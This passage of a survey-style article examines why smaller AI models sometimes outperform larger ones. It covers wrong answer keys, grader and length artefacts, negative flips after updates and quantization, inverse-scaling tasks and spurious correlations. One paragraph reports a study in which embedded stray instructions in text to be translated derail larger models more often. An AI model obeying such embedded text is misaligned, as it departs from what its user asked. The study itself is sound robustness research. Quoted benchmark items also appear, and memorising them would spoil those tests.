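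Land and Bikel's study is larger, with 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Some items are multiple-choice questions, and others involve choosing the best of several responses. For each item, the researchers fitted two curves to the models' results. In one, the probability of agreeing with the key approaches 100% as skill increases, and in the other it approaches zero. They ranked items by how much better the second curve fitted. Among the top 200, excluding items where either answer was acceptable, 95% had wrong keys. GPT-5.4 made these judgements after reading other models' arguments for both sides, and the researchers also reviewed the highest-ranked items by hand.

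The share of suspicious items was below 1% in the multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH, but 32% in one part of RM-Bench, a test for reward models. That part pairs a short preferred response with a longer one that contains a planted error, to test whether models favour length over accuracy. Some of the short responses had lost their content. For example, when one prompt asked for a program, the preferred response was a single sentence that restated the request.

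Even a strong statistical sign that an answer key is wrong can be mistaken. The method flagged 6 of the 165 questions from GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test, although two experts had answered each of them correctly before the test's release. On these questions, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong option. If the keys are right, a small model that guesses is more likely to answer these questions correctly than a large model that reasons its way to the wrong option.

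A search for negative discrimination can also miss bad questions when stronger models do better on them too. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that multiple-choice questions with writing flaws, or with shortcuts that let a model find the answer without solving the problem, generally had higher discrimination than sound ones.

### When the key is right but the grading is not

In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) measured how much the grading method changes a comparison between model sizes. They gave 51,689 prompts to four Gemma 4 models, with 2 to 31 billion parameters, and graded all 206,756 responses. The main grader was another language model, which gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points. On two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (general knowledge) and MedQA (medicine), a program also extracted the chosen letter and compared it with the answer key.

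| Test and model | Full marks from the judge | Correct letter | No letter found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU, 2B | 42.4% | 53.2% | 12.4% |
| MMLU, 31B | 58.3% | 82.1% | 5.4% |
| MedQA, 2B | 38.1% | 42.9% | 5.2% |
| MedQA, 31B | 88.8% | 83.3% | 0.6% |

On MMLU the judge was too harsh on both models, but more so on the large one, by 24 points against 11. The large model's lead was 28.9 points by letter and only 15.9 by the judge's marks. Whenever the judge rejected a correct response from the large model and accepted one from the small model, it created a false small-only win or hid a tie. On MedQA the judge erred the other way. It gave full marks to confident, well-organised medical prose even when the chosen letter was wrong, which raised the large model's lead from 40.4 points to 50.7. (The judge had the same weights as one of the four models, the one with 26 billion parameters, so it was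 not an independent grader.)

The second problem was the limit on response length, which was 256 tokens for MMLU and 512 for MedQA. It cut off 65% of the responses on MMLU and 57% on MedQA. Garg and Sagtani argue that such limits hurt smaller models more, because the 2B model wrote 50–65% more tokens than the 31B model on programming tasks. This evidence is indirect, since response lengths may differ on the two knowledge tests.

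Answer format was the third problem, and it hurt the small model more. The program could not find a letter in 12.4% of the 2B model's MMLU responses, compared with 5.4% for the 31B model. The table's accuracies exclude those responses, and counting them as wrong would lower the small model from 53.2% to 46.6% and the large one from 82.1% to 77.7%. The length limit had cut off most of these responses, so the format and length problems overlap and their effects cannot be added together. The letters the program did find are not fully reliable either, since many came from responses that stopped before the model had finished.

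In this study, missing letters and probably length limits hid wins by the small model, while the judge's harsh grading on MMLU created some. The averages are not enough to determine how many wins were hidden and how many were created.

Grading also affects the all-wrong rate. The judge gave none of the four models full marks on 20.5% of MMLU prompts and 3.0% of MedQA prompts. Garg and Sagtani compare these rates with 17.9% and 16.7% from letter-based grading, and conclude that the judge overstated shared failure on MMLU and understated it on MedQA. But 17.9% and 16.7% are the 31B model's error rates. The all-wrong rates by letter could be much lower, because a smaller model may be right on some of the questions the 31B model missed. The comparison therefore supports the conclusion about MMLU, where the judge's rate is already higher than the 31B model's error rate, but not the one about MedQA.

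### The 17 questions that 67 models seemed to fail

In June 2026, Chen reported that 67 current models from 21 providers, ranging from the cheapest to the most expensive, all failed the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 questions. This suggested that the models shared weaknesses, and it meant that an oracle choosing the best model for each question would score 94.8%.

A September audit found that all 17 questions every model had seemed to miss were evaluation errors. Sixteen had grading defects, such as a key of "x=5" or "864 inches²" that no response could match, and the other involved a truncated answer. The corrected results, on Chen's project page *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), show no questions that every model misses. The best single model is right on 98.8% of the questions, and each of the four it misses is answered correctly by some other model, so the oracle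 gap is 1.2 points. Finding no all-wrong questions in 330 is still compatible with a true all-wrong rate of up to about 1.1%.

Other shared failures disappeared too. Chen had first reported that all the models failed on 10 of 79 GPQA-Diamond questions when they had to answer without seeing the options. Most of those ten made no sense without the options. Each of the 54 questions that did make sense was answered correctly by at least one model. But if a response counts as correct only when all five AI judges on a panel agree, all the models fail on 4 of the 54. In competitive programming, some problems accept several different outputs, and after the audit used checkers that allowed for this, each problem was solved by at least one model. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, all the models still fail on one of 124 questions. Human or machine error may explain that failure too, because blind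 raters found the question ambiguous.

Similarly, Land and Bikel found 27 items on which all 108 text-generating models in their study disagreed with the key. They read these items and judged 22 of the keys wrong and the other 5 a matter of taste. A failure shared by so many different models suggests a bad question more than a hard one.

Unmatchable keys like Chen's don't create small-only wins, because every model is marked wrong. They make the models look more similar and the oracle look worse. A grader that accepts only one way of writing the answer can create small-only wins, because it gives the point to whichever model writes it that way. Chen had this problem before the June paper, when an early version of the grading program took the first letter it found as the answer. Replacing that version changed the measured accuracy of one wordy model, Llama-4-Maverick, by 26 points. The average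 change across the models was 5 points, more than many of the differences between small and large models.

### What a careful comparison checks

The statistical searches need many models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. Someone comparing only two models can instead read the disputed questions, which are usually few enough to make this practical. In the example, exactly one model was right on 130 of the 1,000 questions and both were wrong on 70, which leaves 200 to read.

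Before reading them, it helps to rule out mechanical faults:

- Count how many responses reached the length limit, separately for each model. Garg and Sagtani recommend a limit that cuts off fewer than 5%.
- Count the responses from which the program extracted no answer, again for each model, and compare a sample of the extracted answers with the full responses.
- Test the grader on equivalent answers, such as "7", "7.00" and "$7.00", and on keys that contain units or an equals sign.

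The reader should then solve each remaining question without seeing the key or knowing which model gave which answer. Zhong and colleagues took a similar precaution in their audit of BERT's labels. Questions with two defensible answers need a separate category, because neither model has won on them.

Checking only the small model's wins would bias the comparison, because it would remove false wins from one side and leave them on the other. It would also miss most of the wrong keys in the example, where 10 of them produced small-only wins and 26 marked both models wrong when both were right. Questions where both models were marked correct are also worth spot-checking, because both models can make the same mistake as the key.

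## How often, and on what, do smaller models win?

Smaller models win on many individual questions but rarely on a whole type of question. Saxena and colleagues measured both in 19 open vision-language models from four families: Qwen3-VL (2 to 235 billion parameters), InternVL3.5 (1 to 241 billion), Gemma 3 (4 to 27 billion) and Molmo 2 (4 and 8 billion). Every model answered the same 29,386 questions from eight benchmarks. The models were prompted to give only the answer, without written reasoning.

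### Wins on whole categories

The benchmarks sort their questions into categories, such as jigsaw puzzles or organic chemistry. In each category with at least 20 questions, the researchers compared every pair of models from the same family. They counted the questions that only the smaller model got right and the questions that only the larger one got right, and called the difference the net advantage. With 222 categories and 47 pairs of models, this gave 10,434 comparisons:

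| Result | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Larger model ahead by at least 5 questions | 5,000 | 47.9% |
| Neither model ahead by 5 questions | 5,059 | 48.5% |
| Smaller model ahead by at least 5 questions | 375 | 3.6% |

The 375 cases in the last row contain 4,342 different questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, about 15% of all the questions. These are some of the clearest cases:

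| Category | Smaller and larger model | Questions | Only smaller right | Only larger right |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jigsaw | Qwen 4B, 30B (3B active) | 150 | 45 | 9 |
| Jigsaw | Qwen 4B, 32B | 150 | 44 | 11 |
| Jigsaw | Molmo 4B, 8B | 150 | 43 | 12 |
| Multi-view reasoning | Qwen 8B, 32B | 133 | 38 | 8 |
| Forensic detection | InternVL 4B, 30B (3B active) | 132 | 29 | 0 |
| Basic economic principles | Gemma 4B, 27B | 71 | 31 | 3 |
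| Autonomous driving | Qwen 2B, 235B (22B active) | 100 | 23 | 4 |

The first three categories in the table come from BLINK, the visual perception test. A jigsaw question shows a picture with a missing corner and two candidate pieces. A multi-view question shows two video frames and asks whether the camera moved left or right. In forensic detection, the model picks the real photograph out of four images. On one of the driving questions, which asks which traffic lights are visible, the 2B Qwen model correctly chose red and the 235B model chose yellow.

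A large lead doesn't necessarily mean that the smaller model can do the task. When the researchers reran six of the strongest BLINK comparisons, the 4B Qwen model solved 81% of the jigsaws, where guessing would get 50%, and the 30B and 32B models solved 64% and 61%. But on the multi-view questions, also with two options, the 8B model scored only 52% and the 32B model 24%. On forensic detection, with four options, InternVL's 2B model scored 24% and its 30B model 2%. In these two categories the smaller models did about as well as guessing, and they won because the larger models did much worse.

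BLINK had the highest rate of cases, 95 in 658 comparisons (14.4%). The rate was 5–6% on three other tests of general image understanding (MMT-Bench, MME and MMBench) and 2.3% on MMMU (university-level questions). It was lowest, at 1.2–1.5%, on AI2D (science diagrams), MathVista and ScienceQA (school science).

These rates are only a rough guide to which tasks are less prone to the effect. A lead of five questions is 25 percentage points in a category of 20 questions but less than half a point in a category of 1,109. Such a lead is also hard to reach on a test that is easy for both models. On ScienceQA, six of InternVL's eight models scored above 97%, and InternVL had no cases in 840 comparisons. Gemma's largest model scored only 83% there, and Gemma had ten of the 17 cases.

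If the type of task matters, the same categories should show up in several families. Thirteen categories had cases in at least three of the four families, and multi-view reasoning had them in all four. InternVL had cases in 76 of the 222 categories, Qwen in 54, Gemma in 21 and Molmo in 20. If each family's cases were spread across categories independently, only about four categories would have cases in three or more families. That estimate is probably a little low, because every family is more likely to reach a five-question lead by chance in a large category, but 13 is still well above it.

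### How many of the 375 cases are reliable?

The researchers selected the 375 cases because the smaller model was ahead, so some of them must be due to luck. To test a single case, they treated each question that only one model got right as a coin toss. Qwen's 4B model won 45 of 54 such jigsaw questions. If the two models were equally good at jigsaws, it would win at least that many less than once in a million times. InternVL's 14B model also counts as a case on jigsaws, but it won only 44 questions to the 30B model's 39. If those two models were equally good, the smaller one would lead by at least that much about one time in three.

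By this test, 133 of the 375 cases have a probability below 5%, before accounting for the selection. To account for it, Saxena and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. Correcting for 375 tests left 54 cases, and correcting for all 10,434 comparisons left 16. The stricter correction is the relevant one because the 375 cases came from the full set of comparisons. By the same standard, the larger model was ahead in 2,478 comparisons.

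In each of the 16 surviving cases, the smaller model leads by at least 16 questions. Many comparisons share a model and a set of questions, so the cases are not independent. Most categories are too small for a moderate advantage to pass such a strict test, so 16 is not an estimate of how many real cases exist.

Results from small categories can be misleading. On 29 questions about the mechanics of materials, InternVL's 38B model had ten wins over the 241B model and no losses. The chance of that between equal models is 1 in 1,024, but we should expect some results this extreme among 10,434 comparisons. On the 364 questions about the same subject in MMMU's larger test set, the 38B model was ahead by fewer than five questions.

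Repeating a test can also change the result. The researchers reran the six BLINK comparisons on different computers with the same questions, and each model again took its most probable token at every step. The 4B Qwen model's jigsaw lead over the 30B model fell from 36 questions to 25, while other leads rose by as much as eight questions. Different hardware can round numbers differently, which is enough to change the answer when two tokens are almost equally probable. In 259 of the 375 cases the lead was ten questions or fewer, so a second run might well have erased many of those leads.

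In the strongest cases, the smaller model also stayed ahead in all 11 tests that reordered the answer options, although its lead sometimes shrank. For example, when the two jigsaw pieces swapped places, the 32B Qwen model's accuracy rose from 61% to 70%, and the 4B model's lead fell from 30 questions to nine.

Bad answer keys explain only a minority of the wins. Three of the researchers examined 127 questions that a smaller model had got right and a larger one wrong. By majority vote, they judged that the larger model had made a real error on 84% of them and that the key was wrong or ambiguous on the other 16%. The sample deliberately included extra questions that an AI judge had flagged as suspicious, so the share of bad keys among all the smaller models' wins is probably lower.

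### Does a bigger difference in size help?

Some of the 375 cases compare models of similar size, and in others the model with more total parameters is a mixture of experts with fewer active ones. The 30B Qwen model, for example, activates 3 billion parameters per token, fewer than the dense 4B model that beat it on jigsaws. Among pairs of dense models, however, the smaller one was ahead in 193 of 5,550 comparisons (3.5%), almost the same rate as in the full set. Requiring the larger model to have at least twice as many active parameters lowered the rate to 2.9%.

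Such cases were much rarer when the smallest model in a family was compared with the largest. The smaller model led by at least five questions in only nine of 666 comparisons (1.4%). Four of these were between Qwen's 2B and 235B models, and five were between Gemma's 4B and 27B models. InternVL's 1B model never led its 241B model by that much.

In 87% of the combinations of model family and category where a smaller model beat a larger one, accuracy rose at some sizes and fell at others rather than falling steadily as models grew. A small model's lead over one larger model is therefore weak evidence that it will also beat the next size up.

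### What happens when the models reason step by step?

Saxena and colleagues asked both models in each of the 375 cases to answer the questions again, this time reasoning step by step. The smaller model was still ahead by at least five questions in 96 cases. The larger model was ahead by at least five in 101, and neither had such a lead in the other 178. The smaller model's median lead fell from eight questions to zero.

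The larger models now correctly answered 43.5% of the questions that they had previously got wrong and the smaller models had got right. Across the cases, the larger models' accuracy rose by an average of 5.2 points and the smaller models' accuracy fell by 3.9 points, and both changes shrank the smaller models' leads.

The winner's curse probably contributed too, because the researchers chose the cases based on the smaller model's lead in the first run. Measuring how much of the change came from the reasoning would require rerunning all 375 cases under the original prompt.

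When models reasoned before answering, small models kept their lead more often on perception than on university subjects. The smaller model stayed ahead in 40 of 95 cases on BLINK and 17 of 35 on MME, which asks yes-or-no questions about images. On the MMMU test set, which covers university subjects, it stayed ahead in only eight of 105 cases and fell behind in 41. For anyone who normally lets a model reason before answering, the original 375 cases overstate how often the smaller model would be the better choice.

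### Replacing an old model with a better one

A similar comparison applies when a company updates a model. The old model may be the same size as the new one but is weaker on average, and the inputs that only the old model gets right are the negative flips defined earlier.

Yan and colleagues measured these flips when a 50-layer image classifier, ResNet-50, replaced the 18-layer ResNet-18. The error rate fell from 30.2% to 25.9%, but 4.9% of the images were negative flips. The larger model therefore corrected the smaller one's errors on about 9.3% of the images and made new errors on about half as many.

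Retraining the same model, ResNet-18, produced even more negative flips. The first copy was right and the second wrong on 6.4% of all the images.

Updates that add new categories can cause the same problem. In one ImageNet test in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026), the update reduced the error rate on the original categories from 25.6% to 22.3%, but 6.1% of all test images from those categories were negative flips.

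In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) examined updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families of language models. Most of the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the results of replacing Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3-8B. Its percentages are shares of the questions the old model got right, while the image results above are shares of all images.

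| Test | Change in accuracy | Old model right | New model wrong on these | Share lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 points | 1,196 | 31 | 2.6% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +7.5 points | 3,437 | 180 | 5.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 points | 125 | 15 | 12.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | +2.8 points | 296 | 40 | 13.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | +2.1 points | 1,245 | 365 | 29.3% |
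| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +4.5 points | 147 | 61 | 41.5% |

One of the lost GSM8K questions is about a teacher who gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class who each pay $15. The old model correctly answered $7,425, the total for 33 classes a week. The new model answered $2,925, the total for 13 classes, as if the teacher gave only five classes from Monday to Friday.

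On MMLU-Pro, the new model's net gain was 2.1 points. Of the 3,000 questions, it missed 365 that the old model had got right and corrected about 428 of the old model's errors. Larger improvements did not preserve many more of the old correct answers. Across the five main updates, the change in accuracy on this test ranged from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 14.2, but the new model always missed between 25% and 29% of the questions the old one had got right.

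Results differ between tests partly because some tests are harder. If the two Qwen models' errors were independent, the new model would fail about 56% of the MMLU-Pro questions that the old one got right, and about 6% of those on GSM8K. The actual rates were roughly half as high on both tests, even though the MMLU-Pro rate was 11 times the GSM8K rate.

The old model was also unsure of many of the lost MMLU-Pro answers. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option. Depending on the update, a randomly chosen lost answer had lower confidence than a randomly chosen kept one 74% to 84% of the time. On HumanEval the figure was 44% to 64%, where 50% would mean that confidence was unrelated to whether an answer was lost.

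Each model answered each question once, always taking the most probable token, so the results are real differences between two finished models. But the comparison didn't include a retrained copy of the same language model, comparable to the second ResNet-18, to indicate how many flips retraining alone would cause.

### Compressed and original models

Developers often compress models to make them cheaper to run. The most common method, quantization, stores each parameter with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. The quantized model has the same number of parameters and nearly the same accuracy, but some of its answers differ from the original's.

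In 2024, Dutta and colleagues proposed counting "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), they found that compressed models with many flips also wrote worse free-form answers, as judged by GPT-4.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected published results for 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The models had 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The median share of answers that flipped was 12%, while the median change in accuracy was only 2.2 percentage points. If a comparison had exactly those figures and the compressed model was less accurate, the original alone would be right on 7.1% of the questions and the compressed model alone on 4.9%.

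In 145 of the comparisons, the two versions had the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they answered different questions correctly. The most extreme case was a test of 198 questions, on which the compressed model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others.

Better compression reduces the number of flips. The median flip rate was 13.7% among the older models in the collection, which volunteers had compressed from 2023-era originals, and 4.8% among more recent versions of Llama 3.1 from a commercial developer. The original models also differ in size and training, so the compression method may not account for the whole improvement. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (Saha, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly low rate for vision-language models. Compressing their parameters to 4 bits changed 265 of 9,000 yes-or-no answers, or 2.9%, and barely affected accuracy.

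Some of these wins are accidents of the compression process. Two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use a small sample of text to decide how to round the parameters. Singh applied both to Qwen2.5-7B and tested the results on 1,000 GSM8K problems, repeating the process with five different samples. On average, the GPTQ version was the only one right on 9.1% of the problems and the AWQ version on 8.5%. In five of eight such experiments, with various models and tests, changing the sample changed which method scored higher.

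### Winning a task and winning an input

The jigsaw results are useful because jigsaws are easy to recognise. Sending every jigsaw to the 4B Qwen model instead of the 30B model gains 24 percentage points without judging any individual puzzle. An oracle that chose the right model for each puzzle would gain only another 6 points, from the nine puzzles that the larger model alone solved.

The Qwen update on MMLU-Pro is the opposite case. Only the old model is right on 365 questions, so the oracle gap is about 12 points, but the new model still scores higher overall. To benefit from the old model, a system would have to identify those 365 questions, or at least a group of questions on which the old model wins more often than it loses.

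The same distinction matters when a developer finetunes a small model for one task and compares it with a large general model. If the small model has the higher average on that task, it is the better single model for it, and users only need to recognise the task to know when to use it. The large model can still help, but only on questions that it gets right and the small model gets wrong. The number of such questions can't be worked out from the two averages.

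A specialist's advantage may also have nothing to do with its size. Cakiroglu and colleagues trained geometry and MathVista specialists that had the same number of parameters but different training material. To find out what, if anything, a small specialist gains from being small, a researcher would have to finetune the large model on the same data and compare the two again.

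## Why would a larger model fail where a smaller one succeeds?

A larger model has usually learned more than a smaller one from the same developer, so lack of ability seldom explains why it fails on an input that the smaller one gets right. Chance and bad grading explain some of these cases. For the rest, researchers have proposed causes from the wording of the prompt to the data and methods used in training.

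In some of the clearest cases in the previous section, the larger model scored far below chance, which means that something in the questions was leading it to wrong answers.

### Learning a misleading pattern

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. The organisers received 99 submissions and gave 11 of them third prizes. They gave no first or second prizes, partly because many of the tasks did not demonstrate serious real-world consequences. To rule out tasks that exploited the quirks of one family of models, they also tested the submissions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. Human workers agreed with at least 98% of the answers to each winning task, so wrong answer keys do not explain why larger models did worse.

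One winning task, NeQA, consists of existing multiple-choice questions with the word "not" inserted. One question asks what a beagle is not a type of, and the options are "dog" and "pigeon". Small models choose almost at random. Larger models correctly link "beagle" with "dog" but miss the negation, so they choose "dog". Suppose a small model guesses, while a large one ignores "not" and would answer 90% of the original questions correctly. The large model then scores 10% on the negated questions. Only the small model is right on 45% of them (0.5 × 0.9), and only the large model is right on 5%.

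McKenzie and colleagues call this a distractor task, an easier task that a model can confuse with the real one. They propose three other causes:

- **Memorised text.** In Memo Trap, the model must complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy". Larger models are more likely to give the familiar ending, "fonder".
- **Imitation of human mistakes.** In Modus Tollens, the model reads that if John has a pet, he has a dog, and that he has no dog. It must judge whether it follows that he has no pet. People often get such arguments wrong, and a larger model may reproduce their mistake more faithfully.
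- **Misleading examples.** In Hindsight Neglect, the model judges whether a bet was a good decision, after reading ten solved examples. In all ten, the good bets won and the bad ones lost. In the final question, David had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he won. His expected loss was $46.70 (0.94 × 50 − 0.06 × 5), so the bet was a bad decision, but a model that has learned to judge by the outcome will approve of it.

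These causes are hypotheses, and some of the small models' high scores have a simpler explanation. The correct answer to every Modus Tollens question is "Yes", so a small model that tends to say yes can score 100% without following the argument. Most models did score close to either 100% or zero.

### Does the trend reverse in stronger models?

If a distractor task is the cause, a capable enough model should manage the real task. Accuracy would then fall and later rise as models grow, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the 11 winning tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Accuracy still fell with size on only four tasks, while it was U-shaped on six and rose steadily on one. On several of the U-shaped tasks,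 though, the largest PaLM model was no better than the smallest, so a small model could still have beaten it on many individual questions.

GPT-4 gave similarly mixed results. It scored 100% on Hindsight Neglect, where larger models had been less accurate than smaller ones among earlier OpenAI models. But on Memo Trap it did worse than chance and worse than every GPT-3 model.

Models from 2025 have solved some of the tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of them. All three models scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect, which leaves a smaller model almost no room to do better on these two tasks. The study varied the length of the models' reasoning, not their size, so the results don't settle whether larger models still do worse on the other tasks.

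Newer tasks can produce the same kind of failure. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to process, for example translate, a text containing three stray remarks that looked like instructions, such as a note to output LaTeX. To pass, a model had to do the task correctly and ignore all three remarks. Without step-by-step reasoning, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, passed 66% of the cases, while the largest, a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion, passed 38%. GPT-4o judged the responses, and the researchers found few errors when they checked 200 judgements for each of several representative models.

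Su and colleagues argue that larger models are more likely to interpret any text as an instruction. To test this, they measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. For each dense Qwen3 model, they divided the perplexity of a response that followed the stray remarks by that of a correct response. The ratio fell from 2.24 for the 0.6B model to 1.30 for the 32B model, so the wrong response was less improbable relative to the correct one for the larger model.

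The ratio can't be the whole explanation. After extra training, an 8B model passed 66% of the cases in which the instruction and the text came in one message, about the same as the 0.6B model's average, but its ratio was only 1.51. The 235B Qwen model wrote all the wrong responses, so the larger Qwen models may have assigned them higher probabilities partly because their own style is similar.

### Longer answers with more room for error

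A large model may also be able to solve a problem but get it wrong by elaborating too much. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five standard tests. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with at most 10 billion parameters did better on average than those with at least 70 billion, with an average lead of 28 percentage points.

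Hakim then gave these 115 problems to seven models with three prompts. The original prompt set no length limit, the second asked for a brief solution (for example, under 50 words), and the third asked for only the answer.

| Prompt | Three small models | Four large models | Small models' lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |
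| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 points |

The brief prompt raised the large models' accuracy by 26 points and cut their median response from 197 tokens to 78. The large models overtook the small ones on the problems from GSM8K and the science part of MMLU. Hakim concludes that large models had the ability to solve these problems and that the standard prompts concealed it.

But the large models would probably have improved with any new prompt, because Hakim selected the problems on which they had done badly. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and any change in wording gives it a fresh chance. It will miss about 200 questions with the first prompt. If it is then given only those 200 in different words, it will get about 160 right, so its accuracy on them will rise from 0% to about 80% even though the new wording is no better than the old.

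Selection may not explain the whole gain. It should also have inflated the small models' initial accuracy, yet that fell by only 3 points with the brief prompt. A third prompt that changed the wording without limiting the length would help separate the effect of selection from that of the length limit. It would also be useful to test the brief prompt on the other 1,370 problems, where it may lose correct answers.

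The brief prompt also changed the format. Of the 115 problems, 68 were multiple-choice, and the original prompt for these was only the question followed by the word "Answer". The brief version asked for the letter and one sentence of explanation. The grading program marked a response wrong if it could not find a letter, so some large models may have improved simply by stating their choice more clearly. Hakim checked 200 random responses and found that the program read 98.5% of them correctly. But a random sample could easily miss a problem concentrated in the 7.7% of questions where large models did badly.

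Two of the four "large" models had 32 and 67 billion parameters, below the study's threshold of 70 billion. Hakim also chose the large models partly because they seemed especially prone to overelaboration, and describes the two-thirds reduction in the gap as an upper bound. Hakim writes that 11 models met the 70-billion threshold, but only four of the listed models do, all from the Llama family. The original gap may therefore reflect something about Llama as well as size.

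The results for BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, fit the explanation poorly. BoolQ was the only test on which responses were significantly longer on the problems where small models won. If length were the cause, the brief prompt should have helped most there, but the small models' lead grew slightly, from 23.5 points to 24.3.

Gema and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly, by varying how long the same model reasons. In one task, they told the model that you have an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and then asked how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it did not reason first, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. It tended to return to the irrelevant numbers and try to use them.

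In one experiment, the researchers controlled how long the models reasoned by asking for more or less reasoning. In another, they let each model answer each question five times and compared its shorter and longer attempts. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest attempts to 30% on its longest. It did not fall this way in the controlled experiment, so R1 may have reasoned for longer because it was already confused. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell in both experiments, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

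More reasoning is not generally harmful. It had little effect on standard arithmetic tests, and it helped the larger vision-language models in the previous section. Over-elaboration is a plausible cause of a larger model's failure when a question is simple and contains tempting but irrelevant material. There is much weaker evidence that it explains most small-model wins on ordinary tests.

### Memorising the exceptions

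A larger model can also fit its training data in a way that fails on rare kinds of input. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studied image classifiers whose training data contained a misleading cue. In a dataset called Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background, but it will then fail on a waterbird photographed over land.

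The researchers gave every group equal total weight in training, so the few waterbirds over land counted as much as the many over water. Larger classifiers had lower error on average but higher error on their worst group. On Waterbirds, the best small classifier misclassified 26.6% of its worst group, while classifiers large enough to fit every training image misclassified at least 42.4%. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare. Worst-group error there rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to over 60% for networks that fitted all the training data.

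A large classifier can rely on the background and memorise the few training images where it is misleading. A small one can't memorise those images, so relying on the background would greatly increase its training loss. Sagawa and colleagues argue that large models tend towards the solution that requires the least memorising.

In the simulated data, each of 3,000 examples contains 100 very noisy measurements of the true category and 100 much cleaner measurements of a misleading cue. The cue matches the category in 90% of the examples. Even the best use of the noisy measurements would misclassify about 16% of the examples, or roughly 480, while the cue is wrong on only 300. A model that follows the cue therefore has fewer exceptions to memorise. When the cue was right only half the time, leaving 1,500 exceptions, larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones on their worst group.

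*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) found that size did no harm under ordinary training, in which rare groups get no extra weight. The study varied the depth and width of several image classifiers and of BERT. Among pretrained models, larger ones did better on the worst group of Waterbirds and of MNLI, the sentence-pair task described earlier. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18% less worst-group error than a pretrained ResNet-18. Models trained from scratch neither improved nor got worse with size.

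The two studies are compatible. Sagawa and colleagues also found that, without the extra weighting, classifiers of every size did badly on the worst group. Their result therefore concerns one method of correcting for rare groups, which works for small models and fails for large ones. Most current language and vision-language models start from broad pretraining, so Pham and colleagues' results are probably the better guide to them.

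A better score on the worst group doesn't rule out failures on individual inputs, such as those Zhong and colleagues found for BERT-Large on MNLI.

### Following a trend too far

A more capable model may detect a real pattern and rely on it too heavily. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) studied this in *Is Capability a Liability?* by asking 29 models to forecast quantities such as disease cases. They ranked the models by an index of benchmark scores, not by size. Each forecast gave five percentiles of a probability distribution, from the 10th to the 90th.

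In one experiment, the models saw the early, exponential part of a simulated epidemic, before a public-health intervention reversed the growth. More capable models tended to make worse forecasts. The rank correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.62, on a scale from −1 (every more capable model did worse) to 1 (every more capable model did better). When the growth was linear and then dropped in the same way, the correlation was +0.61. The more capable models did worse only when the growth before the drop was exponential, because continuing an exponential trend leads to enormous errors.

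The result also depends on how the researchers score the forecasts. The Brier score is for a yes-or-no question, such as whether there will be more than 1,000 cases. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold:

CRPS = ∫ [*F*(*z*) − 1(*z* ≥ *y*)]² d*z*

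Here *y* is the actual outcome, *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most *z*, and 1(*z* ≥ *y*) is 1 if *z* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. Lower is better for both scores. Suppose that the outcome is 1,500 cases and two models made these forecasts:

| | Weaker model | More capable model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of 500 cases | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of a larger number | 50% (2,000 cases) | 90% (10,000 cases) |
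| Brier score for "more than 1,000 cases" | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| CRPS | 375 | 6,895 |

The more capable model is better at predicting whether cases will exceed 1,000 but far worse at predicting how many there will be.

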